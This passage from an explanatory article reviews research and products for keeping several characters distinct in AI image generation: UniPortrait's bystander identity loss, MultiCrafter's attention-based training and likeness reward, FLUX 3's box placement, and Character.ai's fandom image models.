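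More references seem to make the task harder. On tasks that transferred a feature such as a hairstyle or a texture, the models' average score was about 11 points out of 100 lower with four references than with two. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of images may not explain the whole drop. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more reference images give the model more patches to process. Putting both characters into one reference image might therefore help. Google's and ByteDance's models scored two to five points higher on tasks that took several elements from one image than on tasks that combined subjects from separate images, but OpenAI's models scored two to three points lower. Those tasks also weren't about keeping two characters apart.

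### One portrait or two

A user who likes only one of the two figures in a picture may want to redraw the scene with a reference image for just the other. *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (Al-Edreesi, Al-Gaphari and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects both faces, using UniPortrait, a system that adds faces from portraits to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The experiment used 119 generated scenes of two people and a portrait of each person. In every scene, one person was the target and the other a bystander. UniPortrait regenerated each scene from the same prompt, using attention information from the original picture but only the target's portrait. This was repeated with three seeds, and face-recognition software compared each face with its own portrait before and after regeneration.

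The bystander's likeness fell in all 304 measurable pictures, by 0.57 on average. The target's likeness also fell, by 0.24, even though UniPortrait had the target's portrait. In about 90% of the pictures, neither person's likeness improved.

UniPortrait did much better when given both portraits. Al-Edreesi and colleagues could compare 287 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair made with the bystander's portrait and the other without it. Adding the portrait reduced the bystander's average loss from 0.59 to 0.07 and the target's from 0.24 to 0.08. Five people then judged 80 of these pairs without knowing which picture was which. For the bystander, 370 of their 400 responses favoured the picture made with both portraits and none favoured the other. For the target, 184 favoured the picture made with both portraits and 34 favoured the other, and most of the rest reported no clear difference.

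The bystander's face unsurprisingly suffered when the software had no portrait of it. The result for the target is more informative, because it improved with a second reference, which might have been expected to interfere with the first. However, UniPortrait uses different added weights for two people than for one, and it represents their faces with 32 tokens instead of 16. Either difference could also explain the improvement.

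The study also can't identify blending, because it compares each face only with its own portrait. A bystander who turned into the target would get the same kind of score as one who turned into a stranger. Both people were in the scene from the start, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user adds a second character to a picture of one. It also used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Still, the result suggests supplying references for both characters even when only one needs fixing.

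### Training the references to stay apart

In *MultiCrafter*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop blending by training the model. They first plotted which parts of the new picture each reference image affected in UNO, an earlier system that adds reference images to FLUX. The areas for the two people overlapped. UNO and similar systems often mixed up the features of two people of the same gender.

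Their solution resembles FastComposer's, which trained each person's token to act only on that person. MultiCrafter does this with the patches of the reference images, so it doesn't depend on the words in the prompt. The training pictures come with outlines showing where each subject is, and the software adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{2\sum_j \hat{M}_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_j \hat{M}_{ij} + \sum_j M_{ij}}\right)$$

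M̂_ij measures how strongly reference i acts on patch j of the new picture, averaged over the layers that matter most for layout. M_ij is 1 if patch j belongs to subject i (for people, only the face counts) and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose that two men's faces cover 100 patches each, and that one man's reference has a value of 0.6 on each patch of his own face and 0.2 on each patch of the other man's. The fraction is 2 × 60 / (60 + 20 + 100), or 0.67, so his part of the loss is 0.33. His part would be 0 if his reference had a value of 1 on his own face and 0 everywhere else. As with FastComposer, the software needs the outlines only during training.

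This training made some scenes harder to draw, such as a teddy bear riding a motorcycle. Wu and colleagues suspected that one LoRA couldn't learn so many different arrangements. They replaced part of it with four LoRAs and a small network that picks one for each input.

They then added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score combines beauty, match to the prompt and likeness. To measure likeness, the software pairs each reference face with a different drawn face and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. This prevents the same hybrid face from being counted twice. If one drawn face had a similarity of 0.5 to both references and the other had 0.1 to each, matching both references to the hybrid would give 1.0, while the one-to-one rule gives 0.6.

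The rule doesn't penalise a face for resembling the wrong person, though, and the average similarity scores that MuDI's researchers replaced had the same weakness. Wu and colleagues measured likeness the same way in their tests, so their scores also can't distinguish a blended pair from two mediocre likenesses.

On 1,000 prompts with two people each, the average face similarity rose with every part of the method:

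| Version | Face similarity |
|---|---|
| UNO | 0.147 |
| With attention training | 0.498 |
| With four alternative LoRAs added | 0.515 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 0.528 |

The best competing system, XVerse, scored 0.412. Nearly all of MultiCrafter's gain came with the attention training, but the first two rows differ in training data as well as in the new loss. The UNO row has the same scores as the published UNO model, while Wu and colleagues trained MultiCrafter on 200,000 new multi-person examples. Some of the improvement probably comes from those examples. A fairer baseline would be trained on the same examples without the attention term.

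The test also gave the reinforcement learning a small advantage. Wu and colleagues collected 160 faces, half of them celebrities, and formed all 12,720 possible pairs. They set aside 1,000 pairs for testing and trained on the rest, so the test pairs were new, but the model had almost certainly trained on the individual faces. This affects only the last row of the table, where the gain was small.

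### Placing characters by box

Regional prompting confined each name to its own part of the picture, and companies now offer similar control for reference images. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 on July 23, 2026, according to *FLUX 3 Model Overview*. The company's user guide lists a limit of ten reference images, which the user refers to in the prompt as "image 1", "image 2" and so on. The user can end the prompt with lines that give each element's position. One box marks the character in the reference image, and another marks where the character belongs in the new picture. The boxes' coordinates range from 0 to 1,000 and are listed in the order top, left, bottom, right.

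For the handshake, Batman's target box could be [150, 80, 980, 500] and Superman's [150, 500, 980, 920]. The boxes meet in the middle, where the hands are, and the prompt can still describe the handshake. Image numbers start at one in the prompt but at zero in the box lines, so "image 2" in the prompt is "ref_image_1" in the box line. A user who overlooks this could put Superman in Batman's box.

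Black Forest Labs' guide calls box placement "a strong hint, not a hard constraint" and warns that an element may fall partly outside its box. It doesn't explain how the model uses the boxes. A hard mask, like those used in regional prompting, would at least block one character's features from the other's region at the point in the calculation where it is applied, but a hint doesn't guarantee this.

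Black Forest Labs also promotes box control as a way to repair a finished picture. Its product page *FLUX 3 Image* says that a user can edit one box at a time and that everything else stays exactly where it was. If that works reliably, a user could remove the bat emblem from Superman's chest without changing Batman. The company doesn't give success rates for placement or editing, and neither page mentions blending between characters.

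Boxes can also work without reference images. The research model in *BBQ-to-Image* (2026) takes a detailed description that includes numerical boxes and colours. A language model writes this description from the user's short prompt. In the paper's examples, swapping the boxes of a man and a woman made them trade places and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

### Character.ai's own models

Character.ai runs an app in which people create fictional characters, chat with them and turn the chats into comics. In September 2026 the company announced its own image models, made by further training the open model Qwen-Image. The announcement, *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), explains that a scene often combines characters from different sources. One may be an anime drawing, another photorealistic, and a third from a different fictional world. The app collects their pictures and writes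 the prompt from the chat. No user checks the result and adjusts the wording, so the model has to get the scene right on the first attempt.

The company trained the model for four abilities, one of which was drawing scenes with several characters. The company says the model can take several character images at once, along with pictures that set the pose, art style and location, and draw all the characters in one style. A separate model draws manga pages, where characters have to stay recognisable from panel to panel.

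Drawing all the characters in one style may make blending more likely, because it leaves only their faces, hair and clothes to tell them apart. An anime girl and a photorealistic man would also differ in line and shading. The company doesn't discuss this. It says it compared its models with the strongest open and closed ones, but it published sample pictures without scores and doesn't describe the training method. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how well its models keep two characters apart, though it is good evidence that a company with millions of users found general models inadequate for this work.
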